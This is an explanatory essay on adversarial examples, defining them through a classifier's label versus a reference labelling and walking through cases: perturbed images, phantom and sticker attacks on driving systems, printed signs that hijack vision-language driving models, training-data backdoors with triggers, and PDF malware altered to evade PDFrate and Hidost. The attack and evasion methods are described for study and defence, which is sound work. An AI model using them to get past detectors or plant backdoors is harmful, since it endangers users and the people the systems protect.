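# Adversarial examples as disagreement between a classifier and a reference labelling: f(x) and f*(x)

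## What are f and f*, and when is an input an adversarial example?

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning system give a wrong answer. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces the subject to a 1988 paper by Kearns and Li and to attacks on spam filters in 2004. It became a large field after 2013, when two research groups independently found a general method for computing such inputs against neural networks, the trained, layered functions behind most image recognition. The usual illustration, which OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) took from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), starts with a photograph of a panda. An attacker adds a faint, calculated pattern, and the network labels the result a gibbon with high confidence, although a person still sees the same panda.

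Calling the network's label "gibbon" for the panda image a mistake requires two labellings. The network's labelling, f, gives each input x a label f(x). The reference labelling, f*, gives x the label it should have. For the panda image, f*(x) is the label people would give. For other systems, f* is something quite different, and the choice of f* determines which inputs count as adversarial examples.

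### The two labellings

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x and returns one label, f(x), from a fixed list. In MNIST, a public collection of small images of handwritten digits, each image is a grid of 784 pixels with brightness values between 0 and 1, and the labels run from 0 to 9. A training program feeds a network labelled images, without any written description of the digits, and adjusts the network's internal numbers until f(x) matches the labels in the collection. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) compared six MNIST models, all of which scored 99% on unmodified digits.

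The reference labelling f* is harder to specify because it has to cover inputs that nobody has labelled. Tramèr and colleagues treat it as an oracle that maps every possible grid of pixel values to its true label, or to a "garbage class", written ⊥, if people could not read the image as any digit. The MNIST labels give the values of f* for only a tiny fraction of these inputs. An attacker uses other inputs, for which f* has a value but MNIST has no label.

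Evans (2018), in *Is "adversarial examples" an Adversarial Example?*, a keynote at a deep-learning security workshop in San Francisco on 24 May 2018, set three such pairs of labellings in one table. (David Evans leads a security research group at the University of Virginia.)

| Domain | Classifier and its label f(x) | Reference and its label f*(x) |
|---|---|---|
| Trojan War | the Trojans' judgement: "gift" | physical reality: an invading army |
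| Malware | a malware detector: "benign" | execution on the victim's machine: malicious behaviour |
| Image classification | a neural network: one label | human perception: another label |

"Trojan" in the top row of Evans's table refers to the people of Troy, who mistook the Greeks' wooden horse for a gift. The horse stands for the input and the Trojans for the classifier. This use is unrelated to the term in machine-learning security, where NIST defines a trojan as a hidden malicious modification to a model that an attacker can later trigger.

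Evans headed the right-hand column "Reality", in quotation marks that matter most for the bottom row. What a horse contains is a physical fact, and what a file does is an event that a machine can log, but a digit is a 3 because people read it as one. Ian Goodfellow, who coined the term "adversarial example" and spoke at the same workshop, does not define truth by human perception. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) takes the standard to be correct behaviour, with human labellers as perhaps the best available approximation to it in object recognition. People fall for optical illusions, and many would struggle to identify a dhole, a wild dog that is one of the 1,000 categories in the ImageNet photograph collection. A classifier that disagrees with a crowd of labellers about a dhole may therefore well be right. The two positions can differ for photographs of animals, but they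 nearly coincide for handwritten digits, where no fact beyond people's reading settles which digit it is, except perhaps what the writer meant.

### Three definitions

Goodfellow also said in 2018 that the research community had no standard definition of an adversarial example. Three definitions are in use. Let x be the seed, which is the input an attacker starts from, x' the changed input, and t the label the attacker wants.

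- Broad definition: f(x') ≠ f*(x').
- Reference definition: f(x') = t, and ℬ(x') = ℬ(x).
- Distance definition: f(x') = t, and Δ(x, x') ≤ ε.

The broad definition formalizes a sentence from the OpenAI post, which Evans quoted in his talk: adversarial examples are inputs "that an attacker has intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake". It does not require a seed, meaning a benign input for the attacker to modify. One of Goodfellow's examples is an unaltered phone photograph of an apple in a mesh bag, a setting he chose because it was strange enough to fool a model. A state-of-the-art vision system tagged the picture only as "material". *SoK* (2024), a framework for studying what attackers know, uses a separate term, "grounded" adversarial example, for one that an attacker builds from a benign input.

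Evans calls the reference definition the "oracle" definition. ℬ stands for "the behaviour we care about", which is the property that f* measures. For malware, the seed x is a working malicious file, t is "benign", and ℬ is what the file does when the victim opens it. A variant x' counts as adversarial if the detector labels it benign and it still does the seed's damage. The variant may be ten times as long as the seed, because Evans requires x' to resemble x only in ℬ.

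The same approach works for images. *SCOOTER* (2025) defines an "unrestricted" adversarial example as a modified image that a human would still put in the seed image's class but that the classifier gets wrong. The definition uses the dataset that the original images came from as its standard for what looks natural, and it does not require the modified image's pixel values to be close to the seed's.

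Every input that meets the reference definition also meets the broad one, as long as t is not the seed's correct label. f* gives x' the same label as the seed, while f gives it t, so the two disagree at x'.

The distance definition replaces f* with Δ(x, x'), a measured difference between the two inputs, and ε, the budget, which is the largest difference the attacker may use. Evans named this version after Battista Biggio, whose group published an early form of it in 2013. An attack is called targeted if the attacker wants a particular label t. In a common variant, called untargeted, the attacker accepts any wrong label. Goodfellow's example of a targeted attack is an intruder at a door with face recognition, who needs the system to mistake him for someone with access and gains nothing if it mistakes him for a random stranger.

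Most technical work uses the distance definition. Evans sorted 21 papers in his talk: six used the distance definition, three used the reference definition, five had no version online, and seven dealt with building classifiers or with software. *SDM* (2026), which presents a tool for measuring how robust a model is, still uses the distance definition, which requires a wrong label within a distance ε of the original input.

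### The assumption behind the distance definition

The distance is usually a norm, a rule that turns a change to many pixels into one number. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, the ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes (the Euclidean length), and ℓ0 is the number of pixels that differ. These norms can rank the same two changes in opposite orders. Shifting all 784 pixels of a digit by 0.1 measures 0.1 in ℓ∞, 2.8 in ℓ2 and 784 in ℓ0. Switching 20 pixels from black to white measures 1 in ℓ∞, about 4.5 in ℓ2 and 20 in ℓ0, so it is the larger change in ℓ∞ and ℓ2 but the smaller one in ℓ0. A budget is therefore meaningful only for a named norm. With ε = 0.3 in ℓ∞, one of the settings in Tramèr and colleagues' experiments, an attacker may change every pixel, each by at most 0.3.

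None of these numbers refers to what people see or to what a file does. Evans states the missing link as an assumption, namely that a small change does not alter the class in "reality":

if Δ(x, x') ≤ ε, then ℬ(x') = ℬ(x).

If this holds, every input that meets the distance definition also meets the reference definition, so an experimenter can drop f* and check the remaining conditions by computer. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) call this the proximity assumption in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, and they expect it to hold almost always when the change is small.

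Some authors state the condition f*(x') = f*(x) explicitly. Wang, Gao and Qi (2016), in *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers Against Adversarial Examples*, list it separately in their definition because most earlier papers had relied on it without saying so. In medical imaging, *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026) notes that many applications require the human-perceived result to stay the same, in addition to limiting the size of the perturbation.

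The assumption does not imply that inputs with the same ℬ lie close together, and often they don't. A handwritten 3 moved a few pixels to the left is still a 3, but many of its pixels have switched between black and white. So even where the assumption holds, the distance definition covers only some of the attacks that the reference definition covers. Where the assumption fails, the distance definition includes inputs on which f was right to change its label.

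Researchers tolerate this mainly because human labels are too slow and expensive to collect for every image an attack program produces. Goodfellow explains that experimenters instead copy the label of a known image to everything within ε of it, and that they should make ε as large as they can without crossing into another class. He calls the resulting contest a "toy game" that is useful for basic research but does not model real-world security. Evans was more critical, objecting among other things that it puts a very unnatural limit on the attacker.

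Without f*, the definition also leaves unclear which of two inputs is the adversarial example. Suppose two images lie within ε of each other and f gives them different labels. Distance and disagreement between labels are both symmetric, so they don't distinguish one image from the other. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) raises this problem but still adopts the definition as the most widely accepted one. To single out one image, the definition must require that f label the seed correctly, which depends on f*. Both Tramèr and colleagues and *SCOOTER* require a correctly classified seed.

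### Which label moves

When f and f* agree on the seed, modifying the input can change either label alone, both labels or neither. The table shows these four cases for a handwritten 3.

| | f* still gives 3 | f* changes |
|---|---|---|
| **f still gives 3** | Someone thickens the stroke slightly. People read 3 and f gives 3. No failure. | Someone edits 20 pixels so that people read 5. f still gives 3. Invariance-based adversarial example. |
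| **f changes** | Someone adds faint, calculated noise. People read 3 and f gives 8. Sensitivity-based adversarial example. | Someone redraws the digit as a 5. People read 5 and f gives 5. No failure. |

The 20-pixel edit is a real example from Tramèr and colleagues, who found that some models still labelled the edited image as a 3. The other three cells are simple illustrations. In a sensitivity-based example, the edit changes the classifier's label but not the reference label. In an invariance-based example, the reverse happens.

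An input in the bottom-right cell, where both labels have changed, can still be adversarial. If people now read 5 and f gives 8, the labels disagree, so the broad definition counts the input as adversarial, though neither of the two named kinds covers it. If the edit leaves a smudge that nobody can read, f* gives ⊥, which Tramèr and colleagues exclude from the invariance-based kind by definition.

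The distance definition covers only the lower row, since it requires f's label to change. The proximity assumption then places every input that meets the definition in the lower left. A search for changes in f's label will never find the 20-pixel edit, because f gives that image the same label as before.

Both failures are possible because people and networks each compare images in their own feature space rather than pixel by pixel. A feature space is an internal description of the input that keeps some properties and discards others. Wang and colleagues observe that a person deciding whether a digit is a 0 ignores the background pixels. The person might look instead for a single closed loop. A network computes its own description in its layers and applies a simple decision rule to it. Two images can be close together in the person's feature space and far apart in the network's, or the other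 way round.

*Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) uses "Oracle-Invariant" for changes that preserve the reference label and "Oracle-Sensitive" for changes that alter it. These terms describe f* and are easily confused with "invariance-based" and "sensitivity-based", which describe f. A successful Oracle-Invariant attack is therefore a sensitivity-based adversarial example.

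### Ordinary errors, and how researchers keep score

A network that scores 99% still gets one digit in a hundred wrong. For each of those digits f(x) ≠ f*(x), as in an attack, but nobody designed the digit to cause the error. The 99% figure also assumes that the test images come from the same source as the training images and that each is drawn independently. Goodfellow points out that an attacker breaks both assumptions. The attacker can choose kinds of input that the training set never contained, and can send the same misclassified input repeatedly. Even an error rate of one in a million doesn't protect the network if the attacker can find one of the errors.

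Finding it is usually a matter of calculation. As OpenAI describes the standard procedure, the attacker takes a picture of an airplane, works out which small change to the pixels would raise the network's probability for "cat", and nudges the picture that way. The simplest version is the fast gradient sign method. It uses the network's loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, and moves each pixel up or down by ε, whichever direction raises the loss:

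x' = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ Loss).

In the ℓ∞ norm this spends the budget on every pixel at once.

Goodfellow calls an input adversarial if the attacker meant it to fool the classifier, whether or not it does. This lets him speak of an error rate on adversarial examples. The three symbolic definitions require the attack to succeed, so under them that rate would always be 1, and a sentence such as "the model got 60% of the adversarial examples right" would be a contradiction.

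The usual score, robust accuracy, avoids the problem by counting original test inputs. It is the share of them that a classifier still labels correctly under the strongest attack tried within the budget. Suppose a network labels 990 of 1,000 test digits correctly, and an attack with ε = 0.3 finds a change that causes a misclassification for 90 of those. The other 900 are still labelled correctly, so the network's robust accuracy is 90%. A stronger attack could lower that figure, so Goodfellow treats such measurements as upper bounds.

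Tramèr and colleagues write the complement, robust error, as an average over test images x with their stored labels y:

robust error = average of max over ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε of [f(x + Δ) ≠ y],

where Δ now stands for the change itself, and the bracket counts 1 when the classifier's label differs from y and 0 otherwise. The label y belongs to the seed. Nobody has looked at x + Δ. If people would read the altered image as a 5, a network that correctly gives 5 takes a penalty for it, so the score carries the proximity assumption with it.

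Adversarial training optimises for this score directly. In each round, the training program alters images within the budget to make the current network fail. It then trains the network on each altered image with the seed's label, so a 3 with calculated noise added is still labelled "3". OpenAI called the method a brute-force solution. NIST lists it among the most promising defences but notes that it tends to lower accuracy.

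### The same ideas in other notations

Papers on the subject rarely share symbols. The table matches the main ones.

| Work | Classifier | Reference labelling | Changed input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evans | f | f*, or ℬ for the behaviour that matters | x' |
| Wang and colleagues | f₁ | f₂, the "oracle" | x' |
| Tramèr and colleagues | f | O, the "labeling oracle" | x* |
| Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues | f | c, the "ground truth function" | x' |
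| *SoK* | "learned model", no symbol | gt, the "ground-truth function" | i |

The asterisk is the symbol most likely to cause confusion, because Evans uses it for the reference labelling, f*, while Tramèr and colleagues use it for the attacker's input, x*. The definition in *SDM* has no symbol for a reference function and instead uses y, the label that came with the original image.

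## What counts as an attack when the reference is what is physically there?

The wooden horse is the oldest case in Evans's table and the easiest to settle, because anyone could have cut the horse open to see who was wrong. Evans quotes the scene on a slide titled "Adversarial Examples before 'Oakland'", after the nickname of the security conference that hosted his workshop. In Virgil's *The Aeneid Book II* (translated by A. S. Kline, 2002), the Greeks build a huge horse, hide warriors in it and take their fleet out of sight behind an island. The Trojans find the horse at the empty camp. The Greeks want the city's judgement, f, to be "gift", because the Trojans will bring a gift inside the walls.

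### The horse

The city does not settle on a label at once. Thymoetes wants the horse on the citadel, while Capys wants to throw it into the sea, burn it, or pierce its belly and probe for hiding places. (The Trojans also disagree in the older *Odyssey*, whose text Perseus, a digital library, publishes. There the argument starts after they have dragged the horse to the citadel, and one proposal is to cut the timber open.)

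Then the priest Laocoön gives the same horse a different label. He says that Greeks may be hiding in it, or that it may be a machine for attacking the walls, spying on homes or falling on the city from above. If it is none of these, he says, it hides some other trick. The Latin word for "trick" here is *error*, which Dickinson College Commentaries explains as a mistake that someone causes on purpose. That is close to OpenAI's definition of an adversarial example. Laocoön classifies the horse by who sent it and pays little attention to the object itself. His rule labels the horse correctly, but it would also reject a sincere gift from any Greek.

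Laocoön and Capys also propose different ways of finding out what the horse contains. Laocoön's spear makes the hollow belly ring, which is evidence about f*. Opening the belly, as Capys suggests, would reveal f* directly. Sinon, a Greek who has let the Trojans capture him, makes opening it seem dangerous by telling them that the horse is an offering to Minerva and that violating it would bring ruin on Troy. When two serpents kill Laocoön, the crowd takes it as punishment for throwing the spear. So the Greeks designed the input and also discouraged the Trojans from checking the answer. On the way in, the horse sticks four times at the gate and weapons clash inside it each time, but the Trojans don't stop to check inside.

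The broad definition covers the Trojan horse because f(x) ≠ f*(x) and the Greeks intended the disagreement. The distance definition doesn't apply, because it requires a seed input that is altered slightly, and the Greeks built the horse without starting from an earlier one.

We can invent a seed, but the kind of failure then depends on which one we choose. Suppose the seed is the same warriors standing in the open on the beach. The Trojans would have labelled them "enemy", and putting them in the horse changes that label while the danger stays the same, so the horse is a sensitivity-based example and also meets the reference definition. Suppose instead that the seed is an identical empty horse, which the Trojans would have correctly labelled "gift". Filling it with soldiers changes f* but not f, so the horse is now an invariance-based example. No single budget ε suits both cases, because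 the first change is visually enormous and the second is invisible from outside.

Human perception can't be the reference for the Trojan horse, because the classifier the Greeks deceived was human. If f* were whatever people saw, f and f* would be the same labelling, and the Trojans would have made no mistake.

### Pictures of things that are not there

Similarly, software that drives a car receives an image, but the passengers need it to be right about the road. For most photographs, "what does this show?" and "what is there?" have the same answer, so training sets rarely distinguish between them.

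In *Phantom of the ADAS* (advanced driver-assistance systems), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) found cases where the answers differ. Each case involves a phantom, which they define as a "depthless visual object" that someone uses to make a driver-assistance system perceive a real one. A pedestrian projected onto the road made a Tesla brake. A stop sign that appeared for 125 milliseconds in an advertisement on a digital billboard made a Tesla stop in the middle of the road. Mobileye 630, another commercial system, issued false notifications about phantom road signs.

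Whether the projected pedestrian counts as an attack depends on what f* labels. If f* labels what the picture depicts, "pedestrian" is correct and the Tesla made no error. If f* labels what is physically on the road, the correct answer is "nobody", and the projection is an attack. A driver looking at the projection could correctly judge both what it depicts and what is on the road, so "human perception" is ambiguous until someone specifies which of these the person should judge.

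Nassi and colleagues say that phantoms are not bugs in the ordinary sense, because the detectors were never trained to separate real objects from fake ones. They suspect that Tesla also follows a "better safe than sorry" policy of braking for objects that only the camera detects. Their countermeasure combines four small networks that assess an object's light, context, surface and depth. By their own measurements, it caught 99.4% of phantoms without rejecting any real objects. So a single camera can provide a good deal of evidence about the physical f*, if the system is designed to look for it.

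The opposite error is to miss a real obstacle because of the picture on it. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tested driving models in a simulator by placing a wall across the road. In four out of five cases, the wall had a full-size picture of a road on it. The scores of the four models analysed in detail fell from around 100 to 0, and some of these models planned a route into the pictured road.

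The picture can't explain all the failures, because one of the four models, PlanT 2.0, doesn't use a camera. It failed even though the simulator gives it the positions of objects directly. The models also did badly when trucks or hay bales blocked the road, which suggests that they had not learned to stop for unfamiliar obstacles in general. The picture did deceive at least some of the models, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the failure this caused.

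A depth measurement would expose both the phantom and the painted wall, but an attacker can also interfere with that measurement. University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) reports that repeated black-and-white stripes can make a system misjudge the distance to an obstacle. Here f(x) and f*(x) are distances rather than labels, so someone has to decide how large a discrepancy counts as an error.

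A written sign can mislead a model somewhat as Sinon's story misled the Trojans. *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked* (Ismail, 2026) describes work at the University of California, Santa Cruz, on driving models that process both images and language. A sign reading "Proceed" could direct one such model through a crosswalk with pedestrians on it. The sign failed with black letters on neon green but worked in yellow and a darker green. The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* describes a drone test in which a sign reading "Safe to land" on a crowded roof made the drone choose that roof 68.1% of the time.

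A person and the model read the same words on these signs. The Decoder notes that the model may still recognise the pedestrians when it follows the sign, so a comparison of object labels could find no error. There is an error only if f is the chosen action and f* is the action that is safe given what is there. Attacks on DriveLM, the driving system in the study, succeeded 81.8% of the time. The researchers used simulations and a miniature car, and Ismail says the method does not necessarily threaten existing autonomous vehicles yet.

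### Stickers on a real sign

When someone puts stickers on a genuine stop sign, the two references agree again, because the object is a stop sign and drivers see one. If the car's software misses it, only the software is wrong. The clean sign is an obvious seed, although the stickers may be plainly visible and far outside any small ℓ∞ budget.

*The Spectrum Strikes Back* (June 2026) describes a similar disagreement without visible stickers, caused by an infrared display on a traffic sign. Cameras detect the infrared light, but people do not. The light is physically there, so in one sense the camera records more of what is there than the driver sees. The classifier is still wrong, because f* here is the sign's message, not all the light that leaves the sign. "What is physically there" can serve as a reference only once someone names the property that matters, which ℬ specifies in Evans's definition.

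Researchers have also tried such attacks on cars that people can buy. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system and reported consistent results in real driving conditions. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) ran a broader test in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, using three published sticker attacks and four vehicle models from 2023 and 2024. They designed each attack on two publicly available networks, then tried it on the cars, whose software they could not inspect. With stop signs and 25 mph signs, they ran 30 combinations three times each.

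Two of the 30 combinations worked in all three runs, both against stop-sign detection in the same vehicle model, and the other 28 never worked. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers when attacks designed on one academic model were tried on another. The team had to rebuild the attacks because none of the original code was public, but their versions did about as well as or better than the originals on the networks they were designed for. The cars drove at 5 mph on a rooftop car park on sunny afternoons, so the results don't cover ordinary traffic.

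The study also changes what f refers to. A network may label every video frame, but drivers depend on what the car displays when they have to react to the sign. Three of the four vehicle models kept a sign in memory after detecting it for one second, and still had it a minute after the researchers had hidden the sign. They cleared it only after driving past the spot. Wang, Xie and colleagues point out that a hiding attack, which keeps the car from detecting a real sign, therefore has to work at every moment when the car could detect it, while an appearing attack, which makes the car detect a sign that isn't there, has to work only once. If each succeeds in half of the frames, the hiding attack can fail completely while the appearing attack succeeds.

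Memory can't fully explain the low success rate, though, because every attack failed on the one car without it, and the car that two attacks fooled has it. The team tested only hiding attacks on the vehicles, so the 6.67% success rate is little evidence about phantoms and billboards. Those are appearing attacks, which this kind of memory should make easier.

For appearing attacks, the choice of reference also determines which fake signs qualify. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) decides this by asking human viewers whether the image contains a real sign. Only 21% took the paper's own design for a normal sign, while 68% identified an earlier design with the word "STOP" as a stop sign. The paper does not count an ordinary stop sign as an attack, because people and models both perceive it correctly.

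The paper's test makes sense if f* is what people see. But suppose someone puts up a perfect stop sign where no road authority ordered one. Drivers and software would both read it correctly, so the sign wouldn't count as an attack under that test. If f* is the set of rules in force on that road, the sign is an attack, and it would fool drivers as well as software.

### Trojans inside the classifier

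In machine learning, a "trojan" is a classifier that someone has trained to respond to a trigger. Like the Trojans with the horse, a company that accepts such a network from outside believes it is safe to bring in, because the network labels ordinary inputs correctly when the company tests it.

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) defines the version that works through training data, usually called a backdoor attack. An attacker alters a small fraction of the training examples so that the network learns to connect a pattern, the trigger, with a label the attacker chooses. In the paper's illustration, the network labels a photograph of a horse correctly, but labels it "dog" when the trigger, a red square, is added.

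They require a backdoor to be effective and imperceptible. "Imperceptible" here means that the network performs about as well as before on clean inputs, even if the trigger is in plain view.

The distance and reference definitions differ here. A bright red square can change some pixel values by nearly the full range from 0 to 1, so an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 excludes it, though an ℓ0 budget might allow it because the square covers few pixels. Under the reference definition, the image is adversarial regardless of the size of the change, because the animal is still a horse and the network gives the attacker's label.

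Other triggers are tiny. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes backdoors for which the necessary change to the input grows only as d^ε, compared with about √d for naturally occurring adversarial examples. Here d is the size of the input and ε is a small positive exponent, unrelated to the budget. The paper also notes that anyone may be able to exploit a natural weakness, but these backdoors require a secret key that the malicious trainer holds.

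The distinction between a planted weakness and an accidental one concerns the classifier's history and who knows about it. A comparison of f(x) with f*(x) includes neither, so the three definitions don't separate the two kinds of weakness.

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that the training data can't settle the question either without assumptions. Many defences try to find planted examples by looking for outliers. In classical statistics that can work because the analyst knows something about how the clean data are distributed, for example that they roughly follow a bell curve. Nobody has a comparable description of natural photographs. A trigger can also look plausible. The team made hats a trigger for the label "cat" by adding them to training pictures of cats and leaving the correct labels unchanged, which produced unusual but plausible photographs.

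Some triggers work even when no attacker has interfered with training. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier predict "tennis ball", and adding antlers to other animals makes models trained on the CIFAR-10 image dataset more likely to predict "deer". "Deer" is clearly the wrong label for another animal with antlers added. "Tennis ball" is less clearly wrong, because the edited picture does contain one, and whether it counts as an error depends on whether f*(x) must be the main subject or can be any object in view.

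Every defence therefore has to assume something. Some assume that the trigger is small, which the hats violate. Others assume that planted examples form a separate group in the network's feature space, and an attacker who knows this can avoid it. Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. Let g(k) be the model's average output on examples with a given feature when k training examples contain that feature. The strength of the feature is then

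s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k),

the effect of adding one more such example. If some natural feature were stronger than the planted one, they reason, it would make a better trigger, and a defence would have no reason to flag the planted one first.

They tested this on CIFAR-10 in eight settings. Without a defence, accuracy on images with the trigger ranged from about 11% to 76%. After they removed the examples their method flagged and retrained, that accuracy was between 83% and 85% in every setting, while accuracy on clean images fell by roughly two or three percentage points. In one setting the assumption failed at first. There were so many planted examples that adding another no longer changed the model's output, so the measured strength of the trigger was close to zero. They fixed this by training on smaller random samples of the data.

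## What counts as an attack when the reference is what happens to the victim?

A PDF file that carries malware does no harm until someone opens it. Before that, a detector can examine only the file's contents, but the correct label depends on what the victim's computer would do if the file were opened. Malware is convenient for studying adversarial examples because a researcher can find f*(x) by opening the file on a computer that can safely be infected and recording what happens.

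In *Automatically Evading Classifiers* (2016), Xu, Qi and Evans altered PDF malware to evade two detectors. Most work on images assumes that a small change leaves f* unchanged, but Xu and colleagues checked the behaviour of each altered file, so their experiment applies the reference definition almost literally. Evans later used the study to illustrate the malware row of his table.

### The definition as an experiment

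The two detectors, PDFrate and Hidost, examine a file's structure without running it to see what it does. In a PDF, that structure is a tree of objects such as pages, fonts and scripts. PDFrate describes the file with numbers such as its size and font count, and passes them to a large set of decision trees. Its score is the share of decision trees that classify the file as malicious, usually with a threshold of 0.5. Hidost checks which of 6,087 selected paths through the object tree the file contains, then calculates which side of a boundary between benign and malicious the file falls on. Hidost's designers wanted it to resist evasion. In their hardest test, it missed 30 of 5,000 malicious files, compared with 28 when nobody was trying to evade it.

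For the reference, Xu and colleagues used Cuckoo, a sandbox (an isolated environment that records what a program does). It opened each file in Adobe Acrobat Reader 8.1.1, which has known security holes, on a Windows XP virtual machine. A simulated internet kept the malware from spreading. The seeds exploit a flaw in the reader and then try to download more malware, so the sandbox recorded the web addresses they requested and the host names they looked up. This record is the file's signature and serves as ℬ.

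A search program made random changes to each seed and used a single score to decide which variants to keep. For PDFrate the score was

score(x') = 0.5 − PDFrate(x') if ℬ(x') = ℬ(x), and the lowest possible value otherwise.

A positive score means that PDFrate labels the variant benign and that the variant still contacts the same addresses as the seed. A variant that no longer contacts them gets the lowest score, however benign PDFrate rates it. The formula does not include the distance between x' and x.

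The search succeeded for all 500 seeds against both detectors. It found 16,985 evasive variants for PDFrate, an average of 34 per seed, and 2,859 for Hidost, an average of 5.7. On one desktop computer, the search took less than six days for PDFrate and about two for Hidost. In one example, PDFrate's score fell from 0.998 to 0.43 while the file grew from one page to 68 and became 14 times as large. Any small limit on the size of changes would rule out this variant, but the file's malicious behaviour did not change.

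Xu and colleagues attribute the result to what the detectors had learned. Most malicious files in PDFrate's training set contained no fonts, because an exploit has no text to display, while almost all genuine documents contain them. A rule based on fonts therefore works well on ordinary test files. But the rule reflects how malware authors usually build their files, and an exploit still works in a file that contains fonts.

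The 100% success rate applies only to seeds that both detectors had caught. Of the 1,384 malware files that worked in the sandbox and survived the study's preparation, PDFrate recognised 1,378 and Hidost only 502. An attacker could have got any of the other 882 past Hidost without changing it.

Xu and colleagues also tested each detector on the variants that had evaded the other. For 388 of the 500 seeds, variants that evaded Hidost also evaded PDFrate, but the reverse held for only two seeds. They suggest that changes to a file's structure, which Hidost measures directly, incidentally alter PDFrate's features. The sandbox result for a variant doesn't depend on the detector, so they only had to recompute f.

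### How good a reference is the sandbox?

The Cuckoo sandbox would be a poor general test for malware. Wepawet, a tool that analyses malicious code, found network calls in 9,688 files from a public malware collection, but only 1,414 of them (about 15%) showed any network activity in Cuckoo. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to the imperfect simulation of the internet and to malware that may recognise a sandbox and stay inactive. If f*(x) were "malicious" only for files that showed network activity in the sandbox, the other 85% would count as harmless.

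Xu and colleagues avoid most of this problem by testing only whether a variant still does what its seed did in the same sandbox. They had already discarded files that did nothing there, so if a variant of a remaining file did nothing, the changes had probably broken it. They add that real malware authors know what they want their own file to do and can build a suitable test for it.

Even the narrower test can accept a variant that has lost part of its function. The signature covers the addresses a file contacts, but much of the harm comes later, from the programs it downloads. Those programs never ran properly in the sandbox because the simulated internet supplied malformed copies. If a seed also copied the victim's documents before contacting its server, a variant that had lost that step would still have the same signature.

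The test can also reject a variant that works. A file might fail in Acrobat Reader 8.1.1 but succeed in another version, or it might fetch the same malware from a different server. In the second case, the victim is no better off and "malicious" is still the right label, so the broad definition counts the variant as adversarial. The reference definition excludes it if ℬ is the list of addresses, because that list has changed.

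Wrongly rejecting variants only slows the search, which still found at least one variant for every seed, but wrongly accepting them would make the detectors look weaker than they are. The sandbox confirmed that each accepted variant had exploited the reader and run code on the machine, so a wrongly accepted variant would be a weaker attack rather than a harmless document.

The same file doesn't always do the same thing when it is run, so ℬ(x) is not one fixed value here. Xu and colleagues had to take the most frequent result as the reference. They ran each seed ten times, compared six kinds of signature, and chose the one that combines web requests and host-name lookups, which worked for all 500 seeds and was among the most consistent. On average, a seed produced its most common signature in 95% of runs, but at least one seed did so in only half of them. The sandbox could therefore reject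 an exact copy of that seed about half the time. The three signatures that relied on captured network traffic did worse, each dropping to 10% for at least one seed.

Xu and colleagues tried Wepawet, a reference that takes less computation than running each file. It can find malicious code in a file but doesn't check whether that code runs in a real PDF reader. Random changes often leave the code in place but stop it from running, so Wepawet classified many variants as malicious that would not have worked as malware. Running the files took most of the computing time, but sixteen virtual machines could test about 1,000 an hour. This is far faster than asking people to label 1,000 images, which makes the reference definition more practical for malware than for photographs.

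### Changes that no working file can have

Some malware studies avoid the sandbox by changing the detector's numbers directly and never producing a file. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, explain why success of this kind may not amount to an attack. They distinguish the problem space, which contains real objects such as programs and PDFs, from the feature space, which contains the lists of numbers that a detector receives. A feature mapping φ turns an object z into its list x:

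φ(z) = x.

An attacker can use the detector's gradient, which describes how small changes to x affect its score, to calculate a list x' that the detector will label benign. But the victim has to receive a file, so the attacker still needs to find a file z' with φ(z') = x'. Pierazzi and colleagues call finding such a file the inverse feature-mapping problem. For software, there is usually no formula that turns x' back into a program.

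Some lists of feature values don't match any possible PDF. Hidost records whether each path through a PDF's tree is present, and a path can't exist without its parent, so no PDF matches a list that marks a parent as absent and its child as present. PDFrate's features include the shortest and the average object length, and a calculation that treats them as independent could put the average below the shortest, which is impossible in a real file.

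Other lists do match a real file, but the file no longer works as an attack. The PDF might open normally without ever running its exploit. If the detector labels that file benign, it is right, because f(x) and f*(x) have both changed from malicious to benign.

Features also tend to change together. When Xu and colleagues inserted pages into the PDF described above, 25 of PDFrate's features changed, including several that had little effect on its score. Pierazzi and colleagues call such unintended changes side-effect features. An attacker who wants to change one feature may have to change many others, some of which could make the file look more suspicious.

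The mapping causes a problem for defenders too, because two different files can have the same list of features. If one is malicious and the other is harmless, the detector gives both the same label and must be wrong about one. More training can't fix this, because φ has already discarded the difference.

Pierazzi and colleagues set out four conditions that the designer of an attack on real objects should specify. The PDF study's score covers only some of them.

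| Condition | What the designer specifies | In the PDF study |
|---|---|---|
| Available transformations | which edits the attacker can make to the object | edits to the file's tree of objects |
| Preserved semantics | which behaviour must stay the same | web requests and host lookups in the sandbox |
| Plausibility | what makes the object look genuine to a person who inspects it | not in the score |
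| Robustness to preprocessing | which ordinary, non-machine-learning processing the attack must survive | not in the score |

Preserved semantics is the condition closest to ℬ(x') = ℬ(x). No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so Pierazzi and colleagues define sameness through a set of tests, Υ:

⟦z⟧^τ = ⟦z'⟧^τ for every test τ in Υ.

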